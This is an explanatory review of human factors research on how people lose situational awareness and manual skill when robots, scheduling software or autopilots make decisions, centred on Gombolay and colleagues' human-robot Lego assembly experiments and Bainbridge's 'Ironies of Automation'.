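# Loss of Human Situational Awareness and Skill When Machine Teammates Take the Lead

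## What it means for a machine to lead, and how awareness and skill are measured

A machine takes the lead in a shared task when it decides who does what, in what order or how, and the people working with it follow those decisions. A machine teammate may be a robot, a planning program or an AI system. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have worried since at least the early 1980s that when machines make the decisions, people may know less about the current state of the task and may gain or keep less skill. Either loss can stay hidden until takeover, when the machine fails or hands the task back and a person has to carry on.

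In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (2017), Gombolay, Bair and colleagues had a volunteer, a human assistant and a mobile robot work together on a set of Lego kits. The team had to fetch each kit and check its parts before building it. Only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had ten minutes to finish each kit after starting to fetch it. The robot could fetch kits but not build them. Software on the robot worked out the schedule and sent each person a message when it was time to start the next job.

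If the robot stopped in the fourth minute with a kit in its grip, could the volunteer say what the assistant was doing, which kits remained and who should take over the robot's fetching? The researchers similarly asked their volunteers who would finish the remaining work if the co-leader were no longer available.

### Which decisions the machine makes

The experiment compared three ways of assigning jobs. In the manual arrangement, the volunteer decided who would do each job. In the semi-autonomous arrangement, the volunteer chose his or her own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. This is a case of mixed initiative, in which human and machine each make some of the decisions. In the autonomous arrangement, the robot assigned every job, and the volunteers' awareness of the team was poorest.

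The robot set the order of the jobs under all three arrangements, so even the "manual" volunteers followed a machine's sequence. Because the labels hide this, it is safer to ask which decisions a machine makes than whether it is "autonomous".

The extent to which a machine leads is usually described by its level of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does, from none to all. The level can be high for one of these and low for another. An autopilot, for example, does nearly all of the steering but doesn't choose the destination. Designers can also let the level change during the work. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) discusses this "flexible autonomy" for people who control groups of robots, where more autonomy reduces the human workload but may also reduce awareness. In shared control, software blends the person's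 input and the machine's into one command to a vehicle or robot arm. Neither assigns tasks to the other, but the machine still influences every movement.

### Being led and standing watch

Most of the older evidence concerns people who supervise automation, such as control-room operators or airline pilots using autopilot. The machine does the task, and the person steps in if something goes wrong. Gombolay and colleagues complained that earlier robotics research had mostly treated the human as a supervisor or paired one person with one robot, which leaves little to schedule.

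The volunteer in the Lego team had a different role, carrying and building kits. Someone monitoring a machine struggles to stay alert while almost nothing happens. A worker led by a machine has plenty to do and can see the rest of the team across the room, but does not need to work out the plan because the next instruction will arrive anyway. It is hard to say in advance which of them loses more, because hands-on work keeps a person in touch with part of the task but also uses up attention that might have gone to the whole. Findings from cockpits and control rooms are therefore indirect evidence about robot-led teams.

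In both positions, somebody else made the decisions. Human factors researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem when people who must take back a task from automation perform worse than if they had been doing it all along. The cause can be poor awareness, poor skill or both, and awareness and skill need different tests.

### Situational awareness and the freeze probe

Most of the field uses human factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the state of the task, understanding what that state means, and projecting what will happen next. In the Lego team, a volunteer who sees that the robot is carrying a kit and that both building stations are busy has perception. Understanding means seeing that nobody can start on that kit yet, although its ten minutes are already running. Projection means expecting the team to miss the deadline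 unless one of the builders finishes soon. A person can have perception without the other two levels, but a takeover uses all three.

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze probe. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness*, a trial with intensive care teams, describes the preparation, in which experts identify the main goals of the session and researchers then write questions for each of the three levels of situation awareness. Participants start the task, usually in a simulator. The experimenter pauses it at a moment they cannot predict and hides the displays. The participants answer the questions from memory, the experimenter compares their answers with the true state of the task, and the task resumes.

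Studies differ considerably in how much they stop the task to measure awareness. In a flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, pilots answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each, and had to turn to the right to write so that they could not see the instruments. Gombolay and colleagues stopped their team once, about 200 seconds in, and ended the session there.

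Scoring can be as simple as counting correct answers, but Gombolay and colleagues counted mistakes. If R is the set of jobs that the volunteer reports for a teammate and C is the correct set, the score is |R \ C| + |C \ R|, the number of jobs wrongly named plus the number left out. For example, if the assistant's true list is "fetch C1, build A" and the volunteer answers "fetch C1, build D, build G", the two false entries and one omission give a score of three. The team score is the sum over its members, and zero is perfect.

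The method has two obvious weaknesses. It interrupts the task, and it depends on memory.

Evidence conflicts on whether SAGAT's interruptions disrupt the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, cites one that found SAGAT intrusive and another in which none of 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any. Gombolay and colleagues avoided the issue by stopping only once, at the end, but a single freeze can easily miss a real effect. SAGAT picked up the difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The review lists giving only one or two freezes among the departures from intended use. Both percentages presume that the expected difference was there to find.

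The objection that freeze probes test memory is harder to settle. *Measuring Driver Perception*, a study of drivers turning left at city intersections, argues that a freeze probe measures recollection, which fades and misses awareness that people can't report. A meta-analysis in the review found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This is some evidence that SAGAT doesn't simply test memory, but it doesn't address awareness that people can't report. A freeze probe also prevents people from looking around, which the volunteer whose robot has stopped can do.

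Real-time probes avoid this by asking questions one at a time while the work continues, with the displays in view, and recording how long the answers take. But the most popular one had a sensitivity of only 64% in the review, and people can put off a question until they are less busy. Self-ratings are even easier to collect, but they mostly don't match the probe results. They seem to reflect how confident people feel and how hard they are working, which are poor guides to the awareness of someone who has been comfortably following a robot.

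Researchers can't freeze a real emergency to measure awareness, which *A taxonomy and rating system to measure situation awareness in resuscitation teams* gives as one reason for using trained observers instead. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, tried recordings of brain activity as a substitute. For now, most of what researchers know about awareness under automation comes from simulators and laboratories.

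An awareness score also can't substitute for a performance score. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Some people get by with a poor understanding of the task, while others understand it well but lack the skill to act on it. It would also be circular to infer from a botched takeover that the person must have lost awareness.

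### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Most later work on skill starts from the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper discusses operators in process industries, where automatic controllers hold a plant steady and a person stands by, and includes some examples from the flight deck.

Designers automate the parts of the job that they can specify, which are mostly the routine ones. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which are watching the controller and taking over when conditions become abnormal. Because the controller now does the routine work, the operator stops practising it and manual skill declines, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Bainbridge argued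 that an experienced operator who spends enough time only watching may become like an inexperienced one.

Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they develop the understanding needed to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault only by using what they know and seeing whether their ideas work. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace this experience.

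When an alarm sounds, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual, but has neither. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency doesn't allow time for this. This leads to the last irony, that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

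Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by uneven evidence. The contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators rests on several studies. The claim that experts become like beginners when they stop practicing rests on the general observation that physical skills deteriorate without use, and Bainbridge offered no measurements of operators before and after automation. The paper also contains cases that complicate its argument. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when the conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more in an emergency with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. The effects of automation depend a lot on how people use the attention it frees.

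Bainbridge discusses computers that issue instructions only in a short passage, which is the part closest to the robot-led team. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly and in a less connected way than people who generate the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". If a person merely carries out orders, the computer might as well drive a more reliable device.

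### Measuring skill with the machine switched off

While an automatic controller is running, a plant holds steady whether its operator is an expert or a novice, so the plant's output reveals almost nothing about the operator's own skill. The same is true when an AI tutor gives a student the next step, or when software marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a doctor. Skill therefore has to be measured by how well the person does the task once the machine's help is removed.

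A test of skill without the machine's help needs a comparison score to make a low score meaningful. It must also separate skill from awareness. Someone who takes over a running process without preparation may fail because they don't know its current state, even if their skills are intact. A fair test of skill should therefore start the task from the beginning or follow a full briefing.

One possible reason for a low unassisted score is that the person never formed the skill. Bainbridge feared this for later generations of operators, because the people who monitored plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand and their successors would not have that experience. A before-and-after comparison finds no decline in people who never had the skill, so the right comparison is with people who learned the task without the machine.

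A person may also have had the skill and lost it through disuse, like the operator who now makes the process oscillate. To measure this loss, researchers need the person's own earlier unassisted score or, failing that, scores from a group with equal experience who kept practising. Researchers who test only current users, and only once, cannot distinguish lost skill from skill that never formed. The distinction matters because someone who has forgotten needs refresher practice, while someone who never learned needs the original training that automation removed.

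A third possibility is that the person could still do the task but gives up sooner than before, having grown used to help on request. An ordinary test cannot distinguish this from missing skill, because an abandoned problem and a failed one both score zero. Bainbridge did not consider this, and the paper's one anecdote about operators' willingness suggests the opposite. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. To separate persistence from ability, researchers have to record how long people try and how many problems they skip, then measure accuracy only on the problems people worked through to the end.

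## What people know about the task when a robot makes the schedule

When Gombolay and colleagues ran the Lego experiment, they knew of no earlier study that had measured awareness in people who shared both the physical work and the scheduling with a robot. They expected volunteers to know less about the team as the robot made more of the decisions. The results mostly matched this expectation, but they come from only 20 people and a single questionnaire.

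### How the experiment ran

The volunteers were 14 women and 6 men from a local university, with an average age of 19.5. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to just one arrangement (manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous). The robot was a PR2, a wheeled research robot made by Willow Garage, and one of the experimenters played the human assistant. The team had eight kits to fetch and build. Two were at the building area from the start, to give people more choice of first job, which left 14 fetching and building jobs.

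The researchers timed each volunteer on every job in a training round and gave the times to Tercio, the robot's scheduling program. Tercio first divided the jobs as evenly as it could. It then put them in order by stepping through simulated time, checking before it scheduled each job that the team could still meet every deadline. If the finished schedule ran too long, it tried the next-best division. Tercio made 25 attempts, and the researchers used the best schedule. In the manual and semi-autonomous arrangements, Tercio treated the volunteer's choices as fixed and worked out the rest.

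Every volunteer then had three minutes to study the finished schedule. The researchers did not mention a test because they didn't want people to spend the session preparing for one. They timed the freeze for about 200 seconds into the work so that each team member would, on average, have received at least one job.

The researchers asked volunteers five factual questions: what each team member was doing, what each had finished last, what each had finished so far and in what order, what each would do later, and who would do the remaining jobs if the robot were no longer available. Volunteers answered by marking jobs on a list with a column for each team member. They also rated how far they agreed with statements about their own awareness, such as "I am aware of what the human assistant is doing."

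### Counting the mistakes

A volunteer's score is the number of jobs wrongly named plus the number left out, added up over the whole team. Gombolay and colleagues work through an example in which the robot has nothing to do:

| Team member | Correct jobs | Volunteer's answer | Wrongly named | Left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | fetch B, build C1 | fetch B, build A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
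| Assistant | fetch C1, build A | fetch C1, build D, build G | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot | none | fetch E | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The team score is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

In this example, "build A" adds two points to the volunteer's score, one because the volunteer claimed the job and one because the volunteer didn't credit it to the assistant, who had it. A job the volunteer forgets adds only one point. Gombolay and colleagues give 14, the number of jobs, as the worst possible score, but by their formula a volunteer who credited every job to the wrong person would score 28. The formula also ignores the order of the jobs, although volunteers had to give it for one of the questions.

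The researchers published statistical tests for two of the five questions. These are the average team scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Question | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current jobs | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.67 (0.48) | 2.13 (1.36) |
| All past jobs | 3.38 (3.49) | 6.67 (5.71) | 7.88 (2.75) |

For current jobs, an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, found a difference among the arrangements (F(2,17) = 3.894, p < 0.041). Naming the wrong job for one person usually changes the score by two points, so volunteers in the autonomous arrangement were wrong about roughly one of the team's three members. They made significantly more mistakes than the semi-autonomous group (p < 0.014). The manual group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

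For past jobs, the autonomous group made significantly more mistakes than the manual group (p < 0.0158), and the semi-autonomous group did not differ significantly from either. The autonomous group's average of 7.88 is surprisingly high, because a blank answer would score only one point for each job the team had finished. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014), which reports an earlier experiment with the same kits, found that teams took about nine minutes to complete the whole model. At that pace, a team would have finished five or six jobs by the freeze. Volunteers in the autonomous group therefore probably did more than forget jobs, and seem to have credited jobs to the wrong people or listed jobs that nobody had done yet.

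The autonomous group did worst on both questions. The semi-autonomous group had the best average on current jobs but did nearly as badly as the autonomous group on past ones, so awareness did not fall steadily as the robot took on more decisions.

Manual volunteers were more confident about what their teammates were doing than semi-autonomous (p < 0.018) or autonomous volunteers (p < 0.044). They were also more confident than both groups about what their teammates had already done. So the people who made the fewest mistakes about current jobs were less sure of their answers than people who made slightly more. This is another reason not to use self-ratings in place of a test.

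### How much weight the result can bear

The twenty participants were split across three arrangements, with six to eight in each, so one or two unusual volunteers could move an average a long way. For past jobs, the researchers lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.0167 because they were comparing three pairs of groups, and the result of 0.0158 was only just below it. If they had also adjusted for testing two questions, the threshold would have been about 0.008, and neither difference in the table would have been significant. The autonomous group did poorly on both questions and was less confident, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is much less certain.

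The more serious gap is that the experiment did not test whether people could take over from the robot. The fifth question, about who would do the remaining jobs without the robot, came closest, but the researchers reported no results for it. They also asked volunteers whether they would know enough to produce a new schedule and whether they would do a good job of it, but did not report those results either. The session ended with the questionnaire, so nobody had to reorganise the work. A volunteer who scored badly might still have been able to take over after looking around the room for half a minute.

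Gombolay and colleagues acknowledged that their young volunteers differed from the working adults in factories and search-and-rescue teams who would use such robots. They also tested only one robot and one scheduling program, and they recommended repeating the work in several factories across different industries. An experienced assembly worker might keep track of the team out of habit, or might trust the schedule more and check less.

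### Why people hand over the schedule anyway

The 2014 experiment shows what a team gains when the robot does the scheduling. Its 24 volunteers each worked under all three arrangements, in different orders so that practice would not favour one of them. Gombolay and colleagues measured how long it took to make the schedule and how long the team then took to carry it out:

| Average time in seconds | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
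|---|---|---|---|
| Making the schedule | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Doing the work | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Total | 897 | 672 | 550 |

The robot saved nearly six minutes compared with the manual arrangement, almost five of them before anyone picked up a kit. Volunteers in the manual arrangement used that time to work out who should do what. In the 2017 experiment everybody had three minutes to study the schedule, but the manual volunteers had already spent time making it. They may have known more about the plan because they had thought about it for longer, and a volunteer who studied the robot's schedule for eight minutes might have done just as well. The experiment can't separate the effect of having authority from the effect of spending time with the plan.

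Volunteers were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had predicted that people would most like to share the scheduling with the robot and would least like to have no say. One volunteer called planning for three workers "a headache". Some disagreed, and one thought there was "something soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers.

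Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues published a longer article under the same title in 2015, which added a second group whose co-leader was a person. The human co-leader could only fetch, worked at the robot's pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper while Tercio produced the real schedule. Volunteers in this group also gave their highest ratings to the arrangement in which the co-leader assigned everything, but their ratings differed significantly between arrangements on only two questions. In the robot group, ratings had differed significantly on nine of the questions about the team and on willingness to work with the robot again. The researchers had expected this contrast between the groups, reasoning that people don't expect a robot to be able to schedule a team and are impressed when it can. If they are right, some of the enthusiasm might fade once the robot becomes familiar.

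Volunteers who had a say in the schedule used it in ways that could affect awareness. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, reported that volunteers gave themselves about 400 seconds of work in both the manual and semi-autonomous arrangements, while the robot gave them 352. Gombolay and Shah could not tell whether this came from distrust of their teammates, generosity or a wish to matter to the team. Volunteers who chose only their own jobs also tended to fetch the kits they were going to build, which made them less dependent on anyone else. Someone who works like this has less reason to watch the others but can more easily remember their own jobs, which make up a third of the awareness score. The 2017 experiment did not examine whether its semi-autonomous volunteers did the same.

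People's satisfaction with a robot's schedule is a poor guide to what they know about the team. In a separate experiment with 18 volunteers, Gombolay and colleagues had the robot produce four schedules that varied in how busy they kept the volunteer and how much of the work was of a kind the volunteer liked. Volunteers with plenty of work they liked felt more strongly that the team had finished in the least possible time, although all four schedules took about equally long.

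None of the volunteers who preferred to cede control had experienced a robot failure in the experiment, and each worked with the robot for a single session of about 90 minutes. They therefore could not weigh the convenience against the drawbacks of having to take over.

### A search robot with its own plan

*Plan or not* (2014) tested 19 students, each working remotely with a simulated humanoid robot. The robot moved through an office building after a disaster, and each pair had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible. The student had a floor plan but could see inside the building only through the robot's camera. One minute into the task, the researchers told the student which doors might be blocked, information the robot did not have. The student also had to solve visual puzzles, which stood in for the other demands on a rescue worker.

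Only some of the students had a robot that could plan the whole search. Both types of robot displayed a list of possible actions and beeped after completing each one. The planning robot also highlighted its next planned action and went ahead if the student did nothing for 10 seconds, while the other robot waited for an instruction. The planning robot therefore led by default, although the student could overrule it at any step.

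Teams with the planning robot searched better, and their students had more time for the puzzles. The students let more of the robot's choices go through as the session went on, but started to step in again in the last few minutes.

The researchers had predicted that students with the planning robot would be less aware of what it was doing, but found no significant difference. They suggested that highlighting the next action had kept the students informed. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The students rated their own awareness on three items about the robot's position and actions, and the researchers did not use a freeze probe. The same questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload (p = 0.98), even though the share of time students spent dealing with the robot differed significantly between the groups. It could easily have missed a difference in awareness too.

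The statistics for awareness are also inconsistent. The article reports F(1,17) = 3.50 and p = 0.67, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.08. If the F is correct, the difference between the groups was close to significant, and with 19 students a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

The two experiments also gave people different reasons to pay attention. The students knew about blocked doors that the robot would otherwise walk into, and they had to follow its route to use that knowledge. The Lego volunteers had nothing to add to the robot's schedule once the work began. People may keep better track of a machine's plan when they expect to correct it, though neither experiment tested this.

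### When a person should keep the schedule

Gombolay and colleagues advised designers to let people keep the main authority over scheduling if they will probably have to step in and reassign work, or if mistakes caused by poor awareness would have serious consequences. The robot can safely have that authority if people are unlikely to need to step in, or if such mistakes would have minor consequences. The researchers thought sharing the decisions would suit many applications.

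The rule is clear for a new robot that breaks down every day, and for a reliable one in a workshop where a delay costs little. When failures are rare but expensive, its two halves conflict: under the first, the person should make the schedule, and under the second, the robot should. Bainbridge worried most about this case, in which people seldom have to step in and are therefore badly prepared when they do. Designers could try to weigh the probability of a failure against its cost, but they would need to know how much worse an unaware person handles the failure, which the Lego experiment did not measure.

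Sharing the scheduling decisions with the robot also has drawbacks. Volunteers in the semi-autonomous condition made few mistakes about current jobs but many about past ones, and in the 2014 experiment sharing the decisions was slower and less popular than leaving them to the robot. It is a reasonable compromise for a team that expects to reorganise its work often, but the evidence that it protects awareness comes from one question put to about six people.

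Any such rule also depends on people noticing when the robot's schedules get worse. Gombolay and Shah pointed out that people often have to act as safeguards, because it is impractical to give a machine full knowledge of the task. A robot that sends people to the wrong jobs may be harder to notice than one that stops moving. Gombolay (2017), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, studied a similar problem with labour-ward staff who received advice on managing patients and nurses in a simulation. When the quality of the advice dropped, their errors in judging it rose significantly if it came from a computer, but not if it came from a small humanoid robot. Gombolay suspected that nurses had learned to ignore screens because of constant false alarms. But a significant rise in only one condition is not direct evidence that the two conditions differ. The staff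 were also experts who could compare the advice with their own judgement, whereas the Lego volunteers had only just learned the task and were never given a bad schedule to notice.

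## Why people lose track of the task while a machine leads

The volunteers in the Lego experiment knew least about their team when the robot assigned every job, but the experiment did not test why. Research on automation offers four possible reasons. People who don't make the decisions may never build the knowledge that comes from making them. Their attention may drift from a machine that seldom fails. The machine's displays may show too little of what it is doing. People may stop feeling that the results are their own. Most of the experiments behind these explanations put one person in front of a screen, so applying them to a robot-led team takes some inference.

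### Following decisions instead of making them

Someone who plans a car journey looks at the map, thinks of several routes and rejects all but one. If a road then closes, that person already knows the alternatives and why they seemed worse. A driver who is given a finished route can follow it without learning any of this. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, call this passive information processing, in which a person watches what another controller does and accepts or rejects it but does none of the planning.

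Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that works out what to do. The researchers compared five levels of control, from lowest to highest: people decided alone, the system made recommendations and people chose, the system acted only if the person agreed, it acted unless the person objected, and it acted without the person. Later the expert system failed and the volunteers had to decide unaided. Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions and measured awareness by asking questions about the situation.

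After the automation failed, volunteers who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than volunteers who had always decided for themselves. Slower decisions went with lower awareness, and people who had kept some control lost less awareness. People under automation could still report the basic facts, but they had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the journey. If they had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely" responsible for the loss of awareness.

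Volunteers who had not been making decisions may also have been slow to decide because they had to restart a kind of thinking they had not done for a while. This could slow down even a person with perfect awareness.

Professional air traffic controllers show a similar pattern. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews two studies of controllers who watched traffic without directing it. In one, the controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In the other, they were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and they remembered less of it as it grew heavier.

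Results from a faster task are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, always with too many to eliminate them all. Ten levels of automation divided four functions between the student and the computer: monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. Students eliminated the most boxes when they thought of the strategies themselves and the computer only helped to carry them out. They eliminated fewer when they and the computer generated strategies together.

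Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also tested 30 people on a dynamic control task. Their awareness was higher, and their workload lower, when the computer selected the option. The argument that making decisions keeps people aware predicts the opposite. Time pressure may explain the result, because an overloaded person has more time to watch the screen when the computer chooses. If so, people who stop making decisions lose the knowledge they would have gained by deciding but gain time to look around, and the net effect on their awareness depends on how busy they are. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the few studies that have systematically varied the degree of automation have had "somewhat mixed results".

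### Attention that drifts from a reliable machine

A person who has watched a machine get everything right for an hour has good reason to look at something else. Researchers call this complacency. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aviation incidents, defines it as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that the system is fine (cited in MITRE's 2021 research review, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*).

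Complacency seems to have a more ordinary cause than a fault of character. Gouraud and colleagues credit Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) with the first evidence of it. In that experiment, people who were not pilots did three jobs from a simulated flight: a tracking task, managing fuel and watching the engine readings for faults. When they watched the engine themselves, they caught more than 70% of the faults. When automation watched it and they kept the other two jobs, they caught far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. They did worse when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job.

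So people gave their attention to the work that still needed it, and a machine's help did not by itself make them worse at noticing faults. This can be a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it causes harm only when the machine fails. However, the experiment tested only whether people detected faults, not what they knew about the rest of the flight.

Reports from real flights are consistent with drifting attention but don't show how common it is. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's incident database that found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of incidents where investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. Flights on which the crew stopped watching but nothing went wrong don't appear in these reports.

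Attention can also drift to thoughts unrelated to the task, which psychologists call mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study in which pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots did not have to interact with the system, they were more likely to think about unrelated matters than to plan the flight ahead.

Complacency might cause mind wandering, if trusting a reliable machine lets people think about other things. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Each volunteer supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on different days. The autopilot made 5 mistakes in 67 manoeuvres in one session and 27 in the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered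 a questionnaire on a second screen about where their attention had been.

Volunteers reported unrelated thoughts in 30% of their answers during the first ten minutes and 47% during the last ten. This share did not differ significantly between the two autopilots, although volunteers trusted the reliable one more (3.82 against 2.93 on a five-point scale). In this experiment, time spent on a monotonous job mattered more than trust. However, the volunteers were new to the task, and an autopilot that makes five mistakes in an hour is very different from the systems that professionals supervise for years.

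When volunteers' minds had wandered, they rated the task as less demanding, and their pupils were slightly smaller in the ten seconds before the questionnaire. The researchers interpreted both as signs that people were taking in less from the screen. They could not show that this led people to miss the autopilot's errors, because no volunteer missed one just before a questionnaire. Volunteers caught about nine in ten errors in both sessions. (The article reports 23 detected errors for the session that contained only five, so it seems to have swapped the two sessions' figures.) As in the single-task condition of Parasuraman and colleagues, people with nothing else to do noticed most errors.

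Researchers have found it difficult to tell whether people have turned their minds elsewhere or are getting tired, because both happen during long sessions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by recording eye movements. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes supervising a simplified autopilot that changed an aircraft's altitude, speed, heading or flaps. After each change, they judged whether it went in the same direction as the previous one. The researchers varied the wait between changes from 8 to 92 seconds, assuming that people disengage more during longer waits, and used time on the task as a proxy for falling vigilance.

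Longer waits led to slower responses, with an estimated difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. People also moved their eyes less often and rested them longer on each spot. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not slow down. Eye movements before a change predicted whether the response would be slow or fast with 56% accuracy at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

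The signs of disengagement and tiredness therefore differed, and only disengagement measurably worsened performance. But the researchers left out trials in which a volunteer gave no answer. They put these at about 10%, although the 1,533 responses they analysed are only 84% of the 1,824 expected. Missing a change entirely is more dangerous than reacting a quarter of a second late, and the analysis can't show whether waiting made missed changes more common. The volunteers also had a break halfway through, which may have hidden some of the effect of tiredness.

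### Too little feedback

A driver with a soft tyre feels the car pull to one side. If software is steering, it can correct the pull, so the driver doesn't feel it until the tyre is too soft for the software to compensate.

Kaber and Endsley describe a similar near-crash of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One engine gradually failed, but the autopilot compensated and the pilot did not realise. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A NASA lecture on automation failures gives what appears to be the same incident as an example of complacency, because the crew did not monitor engine thrust. Both accounts could be right, since the crew could have checked the thrust, but the autopilot had removed the changes in the aircraft's behaviour that would have prompted them to. Accidents are weak evidence for any one cause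 because several usually act at once.

Displays can also leave out what the machine has been set to do. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg on its landing approach. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list as a possible cause that the pilots entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Gouraud and colleagues explain that the selection button showed the unit but the display did not. Researchers call it an automation surprise when a system behaves differently than its operator expects. Asked why they generally avoided the higher levels of automation, some power-plant operators said they "don't know what it is doing".

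It is hard to find an experiment that changes only the feedback. Gouraud and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Kessel in which people who no longer controlled a system responded more slowly and less accurately. But people who lose control stop feeling how the system responds, stop making decisions and lose much of their reason to pay attention, all at once. The search-robot experiment did not isolate feedback either, because the researchers never tested the planning robot without highlighting its next action.

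### Losing the sense of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. If people stop feeling responsible for a result, they may put less effort into following how it comes about. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that this is one reason minds wander under automation, after their experiment found no role for trust.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) summarises a flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues (2012). Participants had to avoid a collision by deciding on a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to confirm. The researchers automated these steps one after another until participants only watched. The more steps they automated, the less strongly participants felt that they had performed the manoeuvre.

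Ueda and colleagues found a different pattern when people kept their hands on the controls. In two experiments, each with 30 participants, people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Software reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage, without the participants' knowledge. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated how much control they had had over the cursor and how well they had performed.

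People steering a cursor with a joystick felt more in control when software removed 33% of their error than when they worked unaided. When it removed 80%, 85% or 90%, their feelings of control did not differ significantly from the unaided level. They were below that level at 95% and at full automation, where the joystick did nothing. People's ratings of their own performance stayed far above the unaided level. Ueda and colleagues explain the fall in feelings of control by proposing that people compare what they expect their movements to do with what they see. In this account, people don't notice small differences and take credit for the improvement, but they stop believing that they are steering the cursor once it is far more accurate than their own movements could make it.

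The researchers doubted that the 90% figure would hold for other tasks. A tanker responds to the controls only after a long delay, so people can't easily predict the results of their actions and might keep feeling in control at even higher levels of assistance. Participants in this experiment also did not know they were being assisted, unlike someone who works with a robot.

The experiment did not measure awareness, which is different from a feeling of control. In the published example recordings, participants' joystick movements strayed further from the target as assistance increased, even though the cursor stayed close to it. Under shared control, people may therefore feel in charge while their own steering gets worse.

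### Which causes fit a robot-led team

The three arrangements in the Lego experiment had much in common, which makes some of these causes less likely than others. Boredom, for example, is a poor explanation for what the volunteers did not know. They were carrying and building kits against a deadline, and Gombolay and colleagues stopped the work after about 200 seconds. In the drone experiment, the volunteers had little to do except watch, and even there mind wandering rose clearly only towards the end of a 50-minute session.

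A lack of feedback about what the robot was doing is not a good explanation either, because volunteers had the same messages and the same view of the room whether or not they had assigned the jobs.

The main difference between the arrangements was who had decided on the assignments. This suggests, though nobody has tested it directly, that not making the decisions explains more of the loss in robot-led teams than in the control rooms and cockpits where most of the theory began. A volunteer who had given the assistant a particular kit had a reason to remember it, but one who had only read the assignment on a schedule had no such reason and had to notice the assistant at work to know about it.

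The results don't fully fit the argument, because the semi-autonomous group did best on current jobs and the argument predicts that the manual group would. The experiment also can't separate the effect of making the assignments from the effect of spending longer with the plan.

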